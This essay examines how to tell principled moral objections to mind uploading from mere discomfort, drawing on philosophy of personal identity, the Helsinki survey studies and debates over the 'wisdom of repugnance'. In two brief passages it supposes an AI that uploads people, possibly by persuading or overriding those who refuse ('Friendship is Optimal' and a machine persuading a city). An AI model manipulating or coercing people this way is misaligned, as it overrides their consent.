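# Telling moral objections to mind uploading from discomfort with it

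## What mind uploading is and what the question asks

Mind uploading means copying a brain's structure and activity in enough detail that a computer can run the person's mind. Nobody has done it to a human being, and nobody knows whether it is possible. Many people react strongly when they hear it described, often with discomfort. Some of them can give a reason that would persuade someone who doesn't share their discomfort, while others have only the feeling. The question is how to tell these cases apart, which requires a fairly exact idea of what uploading would involve and what an objector might be objecting to.

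### The forms of uploading

Proposals for uploading differ mainly in what happens to the original brain. The philosopher David Chalmers describes a version of each kind in *Mind Uploading* (2014) that is concrete enough to argue about.

In destructive scanning, a technician freezes the brain, records layer by layer where the neurons lie and how they connect, and loads the record into a program that simulates how neurons behave. The brain does not survive. Chalmers reports that many expect this form of uploading to come first, and current laboratory practice fits that expectation. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), researchers who map a brain down to its synapses, the junctions between neurons, work on dead tissue, which they fix chemically and cut into slices often only tens of nanometres thick.

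Gradual replacement removes the brain a little at a time while the patient stays awake. The best-known scheme comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist whose book *Mind Children* appeared in 1988. In *Dualism Through Reductionism* he asks the reader to imagine lying in an operating room, fully conscious, while a robot surgeon opens the skull. *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* summarizes the steps. Sensors on the surgeon's microscopic fingers monitor the exposed brain cells until the computer has worked out what they are doing. The computer then simulates their activity, and the surgeon removes the cells and wires the remaining tissue to the simulation. The surgeon repeats this layer by layer until the skull is empty. In another version, which Chalmers calls nanotransfer, tiny robots each attach to a single neuron, learn to imitate it, take its place and move on to another.

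Gradual replacement and scan-and-copy both count as destructive uploading, since neither leaves the original brain intact. Many people still trust gradual replacement more because they think it preserves the person, while scanning and copying would produce somebody else. Wiley and Koene (2015) reject that preference in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*.

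Copying a mind while leaving the original alive would require reading a living brain, neuron by neuron, without harming it. Chalmers saw no sign that such technology was coming soon. The case still matters to philosophers because it would result in two conscious beings who share a past. Chalmers calls the original BioDave and the copy DigiDave. He thinks it natural to hold that BioDave has rights to Dave's friends and possessions that DigiDave lacks, which suggests that Dave lives on only as BioDave.

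All these procedures aim to produce an emulation, a term with a narrower meaning than "imitation". Zanichelli and colleagues define an emulation as something that matches what a brain does by reproducing the causal processes inside it, at some chosen level of detail. A simulation need only match the output. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A convincing chatbot of a dead relative is therefore not an upload in the sense used here, and a person may object to it for reasons that don't apply to uploading.

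Emulation of a human brain is a long way off. Zanichelli and colleagues found that complete synapse-level wiring maps existed only for small organisms, and that the largest piece of human brain imaged at that resolution measured about one cubic millimetre. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced the largest finished map so far by number of neurons in *A connectomics milestone*. It maps a male fruit fly with over 166,000 neurons, while a human brain has 86 billion. A virtual fly with a simulated brain and body drew wide attention earlier that year. By Eon Systems' own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the model largely lacks learning, plasticity and hormonal change, and the team chose by hand how signals from the brain should move the body.

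### Whether the upload is the same person

Chalmers splits the question "will I survive?" into whether the upload will be conscious and whether it will be the same person who was uploaded. An upload could be fully conscious and still be a different person with the original's memories. Suppose someone has a twin who matches them molecule for molecule. The twin is conscious in the same way, but if somebody kills the original, the original is still dead even though the twin lives on. Whether an upload would be the same person depends on what makes anyone the same person from one year to the next.

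On the psychological view, continuity of mind makes someone the same person over time. Francescotti defends this view in *Fetuses, Corpses and the Psychological Approach to Personal Identity* and traces the continuity through overlapping chains of memory. A woman of eighty may remember nothing of being eight, but the chain holds if she remembers being forty and at forty she remembered being eight. A conscious upload that inherits the memories and intentions of the scanned brain has a good claim to continue such a chain.

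On the biological view, also called animalism, each of us is a living organism and lasts as long as the organism, or at least its brain, stays alive. Eric Olson defends the view in *An Argument for Animalism* (2003). Uploading does not move the organism into the computer, so if the scan destroys the organism, then on this view the person has died, even if the upload is happy.

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit argued that both camps may be wrong to focus on identity. He considered a case in which surgeons put the two halves of one brain into two bodies, and each half keeps working well. The two resulting people cannot both be the original person, because they would then be the same person as each other. Yet it seems absurd to say that the original has suffered something as bad as death merely because both transplants succeeded. Parfit concluded that what we have reason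 to care about is a relation he called R, roughly the continuity of memory, intention and character, and that R can hold where identity does not.

Philosophers have not settled whether a person would survive uploading. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity and 17 per cent a biological one, with many of the rest undecided. The survey did not ask about uploading, but it did ask about a teletransporter that destroys a body and rebuilds it elsewhere from new matter. Of those surveyed, 38 per cent leaned towards calling this survival and 31 per cent towards calling it death. Chalmers is inclined to think that destructive uploading preserves the person, but says he would hesitate before undergoing it. The fear that uploading kills therefore rests on a respectable position in an open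 dispute, rather than on squeamishness.

### What granting identity settles

If uploading might kill the person scanned, that possibility is reason enough to object, and no one needs to ask whether there are other reasons. To look for other reasons, we can grant identity, which means accepting for the sake of argument that the uploaded person is conscious and is the same person who was scanned. This does not commit anyone to the psychological view. A court does something similar when it assumes a disputed fact to find out whether the case depends on it.

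Even some defenders of the biological view may think the concession matters little. Olson and David Shoemaker have argued that being numerically the same individual is irrelevant to practical matters such as moral responsibility and concern for one's own future, which may depend on psychological continuity instead. Gurba (2023) disputes this in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*, arguing that any account of identity has ethical consequences. If Olson and Shoemaker are right, though, a person could deny that the upload is the same organism and still look forward to its experiences as their own.

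An objector who accepts that the upload is the same person as the original must also accept that the procedure kills nobody, that someone is there afterwards to enjoy or suffer what comes next, and that the upload is right when she tells her husband she is still his wife. This concession fits less neatly when the procedure makes a copy and leaves the original alive because, as Parfit argued, two people cannot both be identical to one. The most an objector can then grant is that the original person survives as both, in the sense that relation R (psychological connectedness or continuity) holds between her and each of them.

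The concession leaves open how the person came to upload. She might have asked for it after years of thought, given in to relentless pressure, or gone to sleep one night and woken in a computer. It also leaves open what her life is like afterward, which could be rich or could be a pleasant stupor. Whoever controls the computer may be able to pause her, copy her or alter her memories, and no employer or government has ever had that kind of power over a person with a body. People who did not upload may have lost a daughter to a place they cannot visit, or may have to compete with minds that never tire.

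Even people who think of uploads as persons can have these worries. The essay *3. Uploading*, part of a series on ethics and AI, starts from the position that an upload inherits the vote and human rights of the person who was scanned, with several copies sharing one vote. Its author shows no sign of disgust at uploading but considers it more dangerous than artificial intelligence. Uploads could run faster than biological people, back themselves up, duplicate and perhaps improve themselves, and the essay predicts that whoever won the race to self-improvement would rule everyone else, including the other uploads. It also predicts that torture and thought control would work better in a virtual world. This forecast is speculative and depends on a race that strict rules might prevent. Someone persuaded by it has a reason to object to uploading under those conditions, but would have to reconsider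 if the conditions changed. The objection doesn't depend on fear of death or discomfort with uploads.

### What makes an objection principled

An objection is principled if it names a feature that makes the act wrong, and if the person raising it accepts the same verdict wherever that feature occurs. Suppose a company uploads a man in his sleep, and a woman objects that he never agreed. She would also condemn a hospital that took a kidney from a sleeping patient, so she applies her objection consistently. Her neighbour objects that uploading is unnatural, but he has a pacemaker and is glad of it. Unless he can say what separates the pacemaker from the upload, unnaturalness cannot be what makes the upload wrong in his view.

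He may well have an answer, perhaps that a pacemaker supports a living body while an upload abandons one. If so, he has to apply that principle to other cases too. He can allow exceptions, but he has to apply those consistently as well. The woman who objects to acting without consent probably approves of paramedics who treat an unconscious stranger. She can make an exception because the stranger can't answer and would very likely say yes, as long as she allows the same exception when uploading is the only way to save an unconscious stranger.

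A principled objection can still be mistaken. Someone might believe that any break in consciousness is a death, and so condemn general anaesthesia as well as uploading. Most people would think she was wrong about both, but they could argue with her because she has stated the principle behind her objection.

The objector's feelings are not part of the definition. Aversion here means a negative feeling towards something, such as disgust or unease, whether or not a reason supports it. Squeamishness means aversion that no reason supports. A person can have both the feeling and a reason. A nurse who unwraps a gangrenous foot may gag at the smell and also know that the infection will kill the patient if nobody treats it. Similarly, a reader may shudder at Moravec's surgeon emptying a skull and also believe that the patient agreed only because somebody deceived him. The reader's shudder doesn't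 show that this belief is false.

Learning what caused a belief can sometimes show that the belief is unjustified, because the cause does not track the truth. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. Using one against a moral objection to uploading requires showing both that discomfort is the source of the objection and that discomfort is a poor guide in cases of this kind. Even a successful debunking argument does not undermine any separate reason the person can offer. The same caution applies to enthusiasts. Moravec calls his proposals highly desirable and welcomes them as a way for people to keep up with superintelligent machines. His hopes may explain why he finds the arguments attractive, but they do not show that the arguments are bad.

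### Outcomes, acts and agents

People who say that uploading is wrong may be judging the outcome, the act that brought it about, or the agent who did it, including the agent's motives and habits of choice. They often switch between these without noticing.

Suppose a competent patient refuses an operation, understanding that she will die without it. The surgeon sedates her and operates anyway, and she lives another thirty years. The outcome is good, and she may even come to think so herself. Most people would still call the surgeon's act wrong, because he overrode a competent adult's decision about her own body. Her later gratitude would not mean that she had consented at the time.

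A strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, will resist this, because the patient lived and was glad of it. He can count among the results the fear of future patients who learn that the hospital ignores refusals, and if such harms are great enough, he may agree with most people that the surgeon did wrong. But if the operation stayed secret and caused no such harms, he would have to approve of it. Anyone who still thinks the surgeon did wrong in that case is judging the act by something other than its results.

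To judge the surgeon himself, we need to know what he believed and why he acted. If a clerk had misfiled the refusal and he believed she had agreed, he still did something he should not have done, but he was at worst careless. If he wanted practice at a rare procedure, he used her, and he deserves no credit for her thirty years. The hardest case is a surgeon who acted out of real concern for her and would do the same to any patient whose choice he thought foolish. His motive is kind, but his patients cannot safely disagree with him, and that would be true even if no patient had yet refused.

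The patient wakes up alive, conscious and the same person she was, but the surgeon may still have acted wrongly. Granting that an upload is the same person likewise establishes only that the person survived. In the 2012 story "Friendship is Optimal", everyone the AI uploads is alive and content, but a reader who accepts this still has to ask how the AI got them there and what it would have done with a person who kept saying no.

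## Who condemns uploading and what predicts it

Nearly all the research on who condemns uploading comes from one group at the University of Helsinki, and nearly all of it relies on one short story. *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021) includes a full version. In the story, set around 2050, a 42-year-old neuroscientist named Henry Willington believes he has worked out how to transfer a human mind to a computer. Permits for human experimentation would take a long time, and he is confident that his method is safe, so he tries it on himself. He puts a needle in his arm, and cell-sized machines travel to his brain. They carry out a version of Moravec's gradual replacement, cell by cell, until all of Henry's thinking happens in the computer, and then they disconnect. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer.

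The researchers chose gradual replacement so that only one Henry would exist at the end and participants would not have to decide which of two Henrys was the real one.

After reading the story, participants rated Henry's decision on nine items, each using a seven-point scale. Some items covered moral or legal judgments, such as whether he acted in a morally correct way or should be punished. Others covered feelings, such as whether the decision was appealing and whether thinking about it made the participant angry. The researchers combined all nine into one approval score. A low score can therefore come from someone who thinks uploading is wrong, someone who merely finds the story unpleasant, or someone who accepts uploading but thinks a scientist should wait for his permits. No item covered whether the man who wakes up in the computer is Henry.

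### Purity, sexual disgust and science fiction

Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) ran four studies with 952 participants for the group's first and broadest paper, *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* For the pilot, they recruited 268 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For Studies 1 and 2, they tested 160 and 221 visitors to a public library in Espoo, Finland, where they had set up a temporary laboratory. For Study 3, they emailed Finnish student associations, and 303 people completed the questionnaire.

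The researchers measured many traits and used regression to see which ones predicted approval of uploading, holding the others constant. Three stood out. People who placed more moral weight on purity or were more easily disgusted by sexual matters approved less, and people with a strong interest in science fiction approved more.

The table gives the coefficients from the final model in each study. A coefficient of −0.20 means that people who score one point higher on the trait score, on average, 0.2 points lower on approval. The pilot measured disapproval instead of approval, so the table reverses the pilot's signs to match the other studies.

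| Study | Participants | Purity | Sexual disgust | Science fiction | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 268, United States | −0.25 | none reported | 0.10 | 20% |
| Study 1 | 160, Finnish library | −0.23 | none reported | 0.24 | 31% |
| Study 2 | 221, Finnish library | −0.27 | −0.20 | 0.29 | 32% |
| Study 3 | 303, Finnish students | −0.14 | −0.17 | 0.21 | 9% |

In Study 2, predicted approval is about 1.6 points lower, out of a possible six, at the top of the purity scale than at the bottom. Among the students in Study 3, it is about 0.8 points lower. The three traits explain little of the difference between students. The paper gives the same figure, 9 per cent, for two different models in that study, so one is probably an error, but the coefficients are small either way.

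Because the work was exploratory, it matters a lot whether a result was repeated. The researchers calculated that a regression with 12 variables has about a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. Purity and science fiction predicted approval in all four samples, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Sexual disgust predicted approval in both studies that report a coefficient for it, and again in the group's 2021 sample.

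It is less clear what these scales measure. Purity is one of five scales in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists use to find out what people treat as morally relevant. Laakasuo and colleagues treat it as an indirect measure of disgust because other studies have linked the two. But its questions are about morality. Participants rate how relevant it is to right and wrong that someone "violated standards of purity and decency", and how far they agree that chastity is an important virtue. A devout woman who thinks God gave her a body to keep whole could score high on purity and condemn Henry because of that moral view, without feeling any disgust.

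The same doubt applies to how the researchers interpret rationality. In the pilot, people who enjoyed analytical thinking condemned Henry a little less, but the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for purity. They suggested that low disgust, rather than rational thinking, might explain approval. That follows only if purity measures disgust. If it measures a moral outlook, the results fit equally well with people who enjoy analysis being less likely to hold that outlook.

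The sexual disgust scale comes closer to measuring a feeling. Participants rate how disgusting they would find situations such as hearing two strangers have sex or bringing someone they had just met home for sex. It isn't obvious why these ratings should predict views on uploading. The researchers point out that some items involve being treated as an object, such as learning that a person you dislike has sexual fantasies about you. They speculate that people who score high may object to treating a human mind as an object. If so, the correlation partly reflects something like a reason, although it would be an odd objection to Henry, who experiments on his own mind.

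Another possibility is that the scale measures social conservatism. In 2021, Laakasuo and colleagues added a question about political orientation and found that conservatives opposed uploading more, but sexual disgust still predicted disapproval independently of political orientation.

The researchers may have been too quick to dismiss another predictor, concern about preventing harm. In both library samples, people who gave more weight to preventing harm condemned Henry more, with coefficients of −0.24 and −0.25. The link was not significant among the Americans or the students, and the researchers concluded that it was probably a false positive. But the coefficient had the same sign in all four samples. These results would also fit a weak but real link, which one would expect if some participants condemned Henry because they thought somebody got hurt.

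### Changes to the story that made no difference

In Study 1, each participant read that Henry's mind woke in a computer, an android body, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. Approval did not differ significantly between the four versions. The researchers concluded that people condemn the transfer itself, whatever the destination. Only about 40 people read each version, so the study could have missed a modest difference, but it would probably have detected widespread horror at waking up as a chimpanzee.

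In Study 2, Henry swallowed the machines in a capsule instead of using a needle, because piercing the skin is a known trigger for disgust. The researchers also varied whether his heart stopped along with his brain or kept beating, and whether the story described how he felt afterwards. Neither made a significant difference. Henry's brain stopped in every version, so a participant who thinks that a person dies when the brain does would see a death in each. The result therefore doesn't show that people are indifferent to the original dying.

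Pathogen disgust (disgust at germs and decay) did not predict condemnation in 2018 either, even though the story described tiny machines moving through someone's bloodstream. In the 2021 sample of 1,007 people, it had a weak negative correlation with approval (−0.08), accounting for less than 1 per cent of the variation.

The researchers also asked participants directly how disgusting or "dirty" Henry's actions were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). The average was 2.9 in the pilot and 2.7 in Study 2, well below the midpoint of 4, though a minority could still have been disgusted. The researchers used the rating only to compare the needle with the capsule, and they don't report whether the people who found Henry's act disgusting were the ones who condemned it. They show that people who are easily disgusted by sex tend to condemn uploading, but those people may have felt no disgust when they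 read about Henry.

### Whether participants thought Henry had died

Some participants may have condemned Henry because they thought he had killed himself. To check, the researchers gave people in Study 2 a questionnaire on fear of death and four statements about suicide. They report that people who condemned suicide approved of uploading more, and that the result for fear of death was similar. They conclude that people see uploading as a way of extending life rather than dying.

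Their description of the suicide scale doesn't match that report. All four statements favour accepting suicide (one is that people should have the right to take their own lives), and the researchers write that a higher score means more approval of suicide. The coefficient is positive, at 0.15, so on that scoring people who were more accepting of suicide also approved more of uploading. The report would be correct if the researchers reversed the scores before the analysis, but the paper doesn't say whether they did.

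If the scale ran as described, the finding reverses and the conclusion loses much of its support. Participants may then have seen Henry's act as a kind of suicide, with those more permissive about suicide objecting less. Or they may have believed that adults can do what they like with their own lives, whether that means suicide or uploading. The result is fragile whichever way the scale ran, because the coefficient fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for moral foundations. The coefficient for fear of death also began at 0.15, and lost significance in the final model, which included sexual disgust.

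Other researchers have repeated the published version. *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (Thornton, Lang and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the known results in its review of earlier work. The Helsinki group became more cautious in a 2023 paper, which suggests that religious participants may see Henry's act as suicide and recommends future studies that rule out the possibility of death.

This gap limits how far the findings apply if we assume the upload is the same person. Participants who rated Henry lower because they thought he had died would not have that objection if he survived. Nobody knows how many such participants there were.

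### Machiavellianism, the afterlife and a life that matters

The 2021 study looked at who approves of uploading. Some writers on AI safety had worried that the first person to upload might be callous or power-hungry and use the advantage to dominate everyone else. Laakasuo and colleagues recruited 1,007 native English speakers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and measured their personalities before showing them Henry's story.

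The researchers registered in advance a prediction that people higher in psychopathy would be more approving of uploading. That link was weak and disappeared after a small change to the statistical model. When they replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism, a calculating and manipulative outlook, they found a link that held up when they varied the model. They describe the analysis behind this finding as preregistered in the abstract but exploratory in the body of the paper, so the finding still needs testing on new people.

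The link is also small. Machiavellianism correlated with approval at 0.18 and sexual disgust at −0.32, which account for about 3 and 10 per cent of the variation respectively. One item measuring Machiavellianism is "Most people can be manipulated", which a wary but decent person might well accept. And participants who approve of Henry's decision haven't said that they would upload themselves, let alone use the power to rule anyone.

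Utilitarianism predicted approval better than Machiavellianism did, correlating with it at 0.26. The researchers measured utilitarianism with 12 dilemmas in which a person can harm one individual to save others or spare them worse suffering, such as pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley or taking a man's kidney against his will to save a family of six. People who find such acts acceptable seem to give great weight to results, and Henry's story has a good result. Approval can therefore follow from a moral view, as condemnation can.

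In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) compared the same 1,007 people by what they believed about death. The 298 who thought the soul or personality ends with the body gave Henry an average approval rating of 4.58 out of 7. The 369 who were uncertain gave him 4.21, and the 340 who believed in some kind of afterlife gave him 3.91. All three averages are close to the midpoint, and the sample as a whole leaned very slightly towards approval.

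The researchers also measured existential mattering, the sense that one's life is significant in the larger scheme of things, with items such as "Even considering how big the universe is, I can say that my life matters". People who scored higher approved less of uploading, with a correlation of −0.19. The link held among believers, non-believers and the uncertain, and was steepest among the uncertain. Having a sense of purpose and finding one's life comprehensible were much more weakly linked to approval, at −0.08 and −0.09, and these links disappeared once the researchers controlled for mattering.

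Laakasuo and colleagues point out that expecting an afterlife may explain why someone has no use for a digital one, but not why they disapprove of it. Most people who don't need glasses don't object to others wearing them. The researchers think it more likely that believers hold some further moral view, perhaps that only God may decide when a life ends. A believer who condemns Henry on that ground is applying a principle, and one could ask her whether she also rejects heart surgery. The questionnaire cannot distinguish her from a believer who found the story creepy. The researchers acknowledge that they found associations they cannot fully explain.

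### What people would want for themselves

Judging that Henry did wrong is different from not wanting to be uploaded. More recent surveys have mostly asked whether people want to be uploaded, and have found lukewarm interest.

Thornton and colleagues built a website that told the stories of two uploaded characters, using clips from the television series *Upload* and the video game *Soma*. They recruited 128 people through Prolific in 2023 and early 2024, and the average participant spent over an hour on the site. Before seeing the stories, participants were slightly more favourable to uploading than not. The researchers report that favourability had risen over the previous few years, as had the number of people who would upload if their body were dying, but the trend is tentative because the sample was small.

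These participants cared a good deal about where they would be uploaded. Just over half wanted a physical body, many others said it would depend on the kind of body, and life as an avatar in a virtual world was the least popular choice. But in the Helsinki experiment, the destination made no detectable difference to how people judged Henry. These results are compatible, because people can dread living as an avatar without thinking it wrong for someone else to choose it.

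Participants saw staying connected to loved ones as the main benefit, and they worried that this kind of technology would widen the gap between the privileged and everyone else. People can have this concern about fairness without feeling any distaste for uploads.

Some of the reluctance may extend to brain technology in general. Thornton and colleagues describe a 2016 Pew Research Center poll in which about two-thirds of Americans were worried about implanting chips in healthy people's brains to improve their thinking and would not want one themselves.

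*Acceptance of cybernetic avatars for capability enhancement* (Aymerich-Franch, Taha and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent survey, asked 1,001 Dubai residents which of 16 uses of robotic and virtual avatars they would like to see in an ideal future society. Transferring consciousness to an avatar to achieve immortality came last, with about 35 per cent agreeing, 35 per cent disagreeing and 30 per cent neutral, while 78 per cent wanted avatars that would let them speak with people in other languages. Since 85 per cent had a fairly or very positive view of robots, the result probably doesn't reflect a general dislike of machines. The researchers suggest that ethical, philosophical and possibly religious concerns lie behind it, but a single question about what people would like cannot show that, because some of those who disagreed may simply not want to live forever.

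Even people with a strong interest in uploading can have doubts about it. Biostasis preserves people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them, and one proposed way of reviving them is to emulate the preserved brain. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) reports that 16 of 22 respondents at least leaned towards yes when asked whether emulation would genuinely revive them, five leaned towards no or were fairly sure it would not, and one was unsure. The five doubters probably think that the person who woke up would be somebody else. Squeamishness about the technology is an unlikely explanation, because they work in a field devoted to bringing people back.

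### Explaining approval as well as condemnation

The Helsinki results don't show that critics of uploading are merely disgusted, because none of the studies deliberately raised or lowered disgust to see whether participants' judgements of uploading changed. Separate experiments have tested whether doing so changes moral judgements in general. In the uploading studies, a strict upbringing could have made some participants both easily disgusted by sex and opposed to tampering with human nature, without either causing the other. The measured traits also left most of the variation in approval unexplained, about two-thirds even in Study 2, and some of that may reflect reasons that participants were never asked for.

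Anyone who dismisses critics because of these correlations would have to dismiss supporters too. Approval correlated with interest in science fiction in all four of the 2018 samples, and Thornton and colleagues report the same link in a 2020 survey. Long exposure to stories about uploading may make the idea feel normal, but that doesn't show it is acceptable. Fans may also have thought about the objections and found answers, or people who already like the idea may seek out the stories. Approval also correlated with Machiavellianism, and perhaps with fear of death. Someone terrified of dying has a motive to believe that uploading is fine but, as with Moravec's hopes, the motive doesn't make their arguments bad, and neither does a critic's tendency to feel disgust discredit the critic's arguments.

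The Helsinki studies have a more basic limitation as a guide to judging an AI that uploads humanity. Henry is a competent adult who understands the procedure better than anyone else, chooses it freely and tries it only on himself. No participant had to judge a scientist who uploaded an unwilling colleague, or a machine that persuaded a whole city to upload. A participant who fully approved of Henry's choice might call the first case kidnapping, and might want to know exactly what the machine had told people before judging the second.

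## Whether repugnance is evidence that something is wrong

A person who recoils from uploading and can't say why may still take her reaction as evidence that it is wrong. An experienced nurse sometimes feels that a patient is about to get worse before she can name a symptom, and a sensible doctor will check on the patient. Repugnance might likewise be an early response to a wrong that the person hasn't yet put into words. Or it might be more like a fear of spiders, which can be just as strong when the spider is harmless.

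### Kass's argument from cloning

The best-known defence of repugnance concerns human cloning. In early 1997, British scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult ewe. That June, the bioethicist Leon Kass called for a ban on human cloning in his essay *The Wisdom of Repugnance*. He later expanded it for a law review (Kass 1998).

Kass begins by observing that people of every kind find human cloning revolting, including believers, atheists, scientists and ordinary people, and that most of them cannot explain why. Even Dolly's creator said he would find it offensive. Kass concedes that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. He adds that this has not always been for the better, which implies that sometimes it has.

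In crucial cases, however, Kass thinks that repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully articulate. His examples include father-daughter incest (even with consent), sex with animals, eating human flesh, rape and murder. He doubts that anyone can give an argument equal to the horror of these acts, and he points out that nobody distrusts the horror for that reason. Someone who thought that incest was wrong only because it risks birth defects would seem to have missed what is wrong with it.

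Kass puts cloning in the same group. He says people recoil from it because they sense without argument "the violation of things that we rightfully hold dear", not because it is new or strange. He concludes that widespread horror is prima facie evidence of a violation, meaning it stands until someone rebuts it. In his view, the burden of argument falls entirely on those who would dismiss the horror as timidity or superstition.

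Kass's argument is weakest where it groups cloning with incest. He has conceded that people were right to give up some of their repugnances, and the feeling itself doesn't show whether it is one of those. A man who recoiled from interracial marriage in 1950 might also have said that he sensed the violation of something he rightfully held dear, but he would have needed some ground other than his feeling to show that he held it rightfully.

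Kass's examples also support him less than they seem to. Rape and murder injure people who have not agreed to them, and someone incapable of disgust could see why that is wrong. The examples show that repugnance often accompanies acts people already have good reason to condemn, but not how often it accompanies harmless ones.

Kass also offers reasons. He argues that cloning would confuse a child's sense of identity, turn procreation into manufacture and give parents despotic control over who their child is. He also argues that any attempt would be an unethical experiment on the child, because the risk of deformity is so high. The scientists who produced Dolly transferred 277 adult nuclei and got one live lamb. A reader who feels no revulsion could accept this last objection and raise it against the first attempts to upload a human being, but it would no longer apply if the procedure became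 safe.

### Feelings that carry a thought

The philosopher Mary Midgley gave a more cautious defence of the "yuk factor" in *Biotechnology and Monstrosity* (2000). She argued that repugnance sometimes turns out to rest on legitimate objections, which people can, with time, spell out, weigh, and endorse or dismiss. Kass thinks repugnance can keep its authority even if nobody ever fully explains it, whereas Midgley treats it as a reason to look for an explanation and accepts that the search may fail. She says disgust can come from a chance association or from mere physical revulsion, such as a horror of cats.

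Midgley's best example is the history of cruelty. In the sixteenth century, Montaigne and a few others expressed disgust at judicial torture, which most people around them took for granted. The strength of their feeling made others listen, and over the following centuries reformers worked out the reasons against torture and changed the law. Requiring Montaigne to have a complete theory before he objected would have been a mistake.

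But Montaigne's disgust included sympathy for people in pain, and pain is an obvious reason to think something is wrong. A reader who shudders at a robot surgeon emptying a skull may not be responding to anyone's suffering, since the patient feels none. Midgley's example shows that a strong feeling can come before the arguments, but it gives less support to feelings with no visible connection to harm or injustice.

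Her method is useful even when the feeling is a poor guide, because it produces a claim that others can dispute. When she spells out the disgust at genetic engineering, she finds the thought that species have boundaries engineers ought to respect. Gonzalez-Arnal replies in *Are chimeras ‘natural’?* that current evolutionary theory does not make chimeras, organisms that combine material from different species, unnatural, and concludes that disgust should not count when we evaluate the technology.

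Midgley also suspects that people worry most about the hype, the money and the speed with which enthusiasts want to remake living things, and this reply does not address that worry. Someone uneasy about uploading might realize that she is really objecting to a company that promises everyone immortality within five years, and she could make the same complaint about a new drug.

### Why critics distrust disgust

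Other philosophers think disgust is an especially bad guide to wrongness. Martha Nussbaum argues in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) that disgust rests on fantasies of contamination. People treat certain things as spoiling whatever they touch, often when there is no real danger, and then extend this to other people. On her account, disgust also expresses a wish to escape our animal nature, with its decay and death, and majorities satisfy that wish by treating a despised group as dirty, as Nazi propaganda did with Jews. Fischer's *Disgust as Heuristic* quotes her conclusion that it is irrational "across the board" to use disgust as a guide to wrongness.

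Daniel Kelly reaches a similar conclusion from evolution in *Yuck!* (2011). Disgust helped our ancestors avoid poisons and disease. It works best if it reacts too often, because refusing a safe meal does little harm, while eating a contaminated one can kill. It also has to be flexible, since no inherited list could cover every object that might carry germs. That flexibility allowed societies to use disgust for other purposes, such as enforcing rules about food and sex and marking who belongs to the group. Kelly sees no reason to expect a response with this history to be a reliable guide to ethics. Landy and Piazza, in *Re-Evaluating Moral Disgust*, agree that disgust probably evolved to protect against toxins and pathogens, but describe its role in condemning immoral acts as more controversial.

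Fischer reports two replies to these criticisms from defenders of disgust. The first is that the same criticisms would discredit every emotion, since anger and fear also misfire, vary between cultures and have evolutionary histories that don't match their present moral uses. The second is that a list of disgust's failures shows that it can mislead people, not that it usually does.

The second reply is stronger than the first, because disgust does differ from anger. People usually get angry because they think somebody has done something wrong, whereas a rotting carcass can disgust them when nobody has done anything. But neither Nussbaum's nor Kelly's account rules out that disgust is reliable about some subjects and unreliable about others.

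### A rule of thumb with a track record

One way to defend disgust is to find a morally important property that it detects. The philosopher Alexandra Plakias proposes social contagion, the tendency of bad behaviour to spread from one person to another. Fischer finds that disgust and social contagion often occur without each other. Hiding tips from the tax office and passing on secrets both spread easily, yet few people find them disgusting. In 2001 a German man killed and ate a volunteer who had answered his advertisement. This was extremely disgusting, but it probably would not have spread even if nobody had felt disgust.

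Fischer suggests that disgust can be useful without detecting any such property. He thinks it triggers a rule of thumb that an act is wrong if it is disgusting and members of one's own community wouldn't do it. The second condition explains why people don't condemn cleaning toilets, a disgusting job that members of their community do every day. Such a rule is only as good as the community's norms, and a person should stop relying on it where it keeps failing.

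He illustrates this with an imaginary man called Steve. Gay sex disgusts Steve, but he discovers that neither he nor his community has a good argument against it, and he stops treating his disgust as evidence. After the same thing happens with several other sexual practices, he has no reason to trust his disgust when he hears of a new one. Steve is also disgusted by dogfighting and factory farms, and he easily finds good reasons to condemn them. So when slaughter on a well-run family farm disgusts him, he may trust the feeling for a while even though he can't yet justify it. If he never finds a justification, he should eventually give up the belief that the slaughter is wrong.

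On this view, Kass would have been justified in condemning cloning if good arguments had supported the conservative ideals behind his repugnance and if disgust had been a reliable guide to new technology in the past. Fischer doubts that either condition holds, and sees no wisdom in repugnance about cloning.

The rule is hard to apply to uploading because it isn't clear what "we" would do. Nobody has had the choice, and surveys find people divided. It is also unclear which record to consult, because uploading is a new technology but may also involve cutting up a corpse and giving somebody power over a helpless person. Someone disgusted by a firm that edits its customers' memories can cite a long history of justified disgust at how the powerful treat people in their custody, but someone disgusted by the idea of a mind running on silicon has no such history to cite.

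### Whether disgust produces the judgement

Kass and many of his critics assume that disgust plays a large part in producing moral judgements. In *Repugnance as Performance Error*, May (2016) argues that it plays hardly any part.

A person may feel disgust because she has already judged an act to be wrong. In that case, May points out, her disgust can't be evidence for the judgement. Some experimental evidence supports this order of events. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) describes a study in which participants read about a moral violation and then filled in incomplete words. They were more likely to turn REVOL_ING into "revolting" than "revolving". They were also more likely to choose a cleaning product when offered a gift afterwards.

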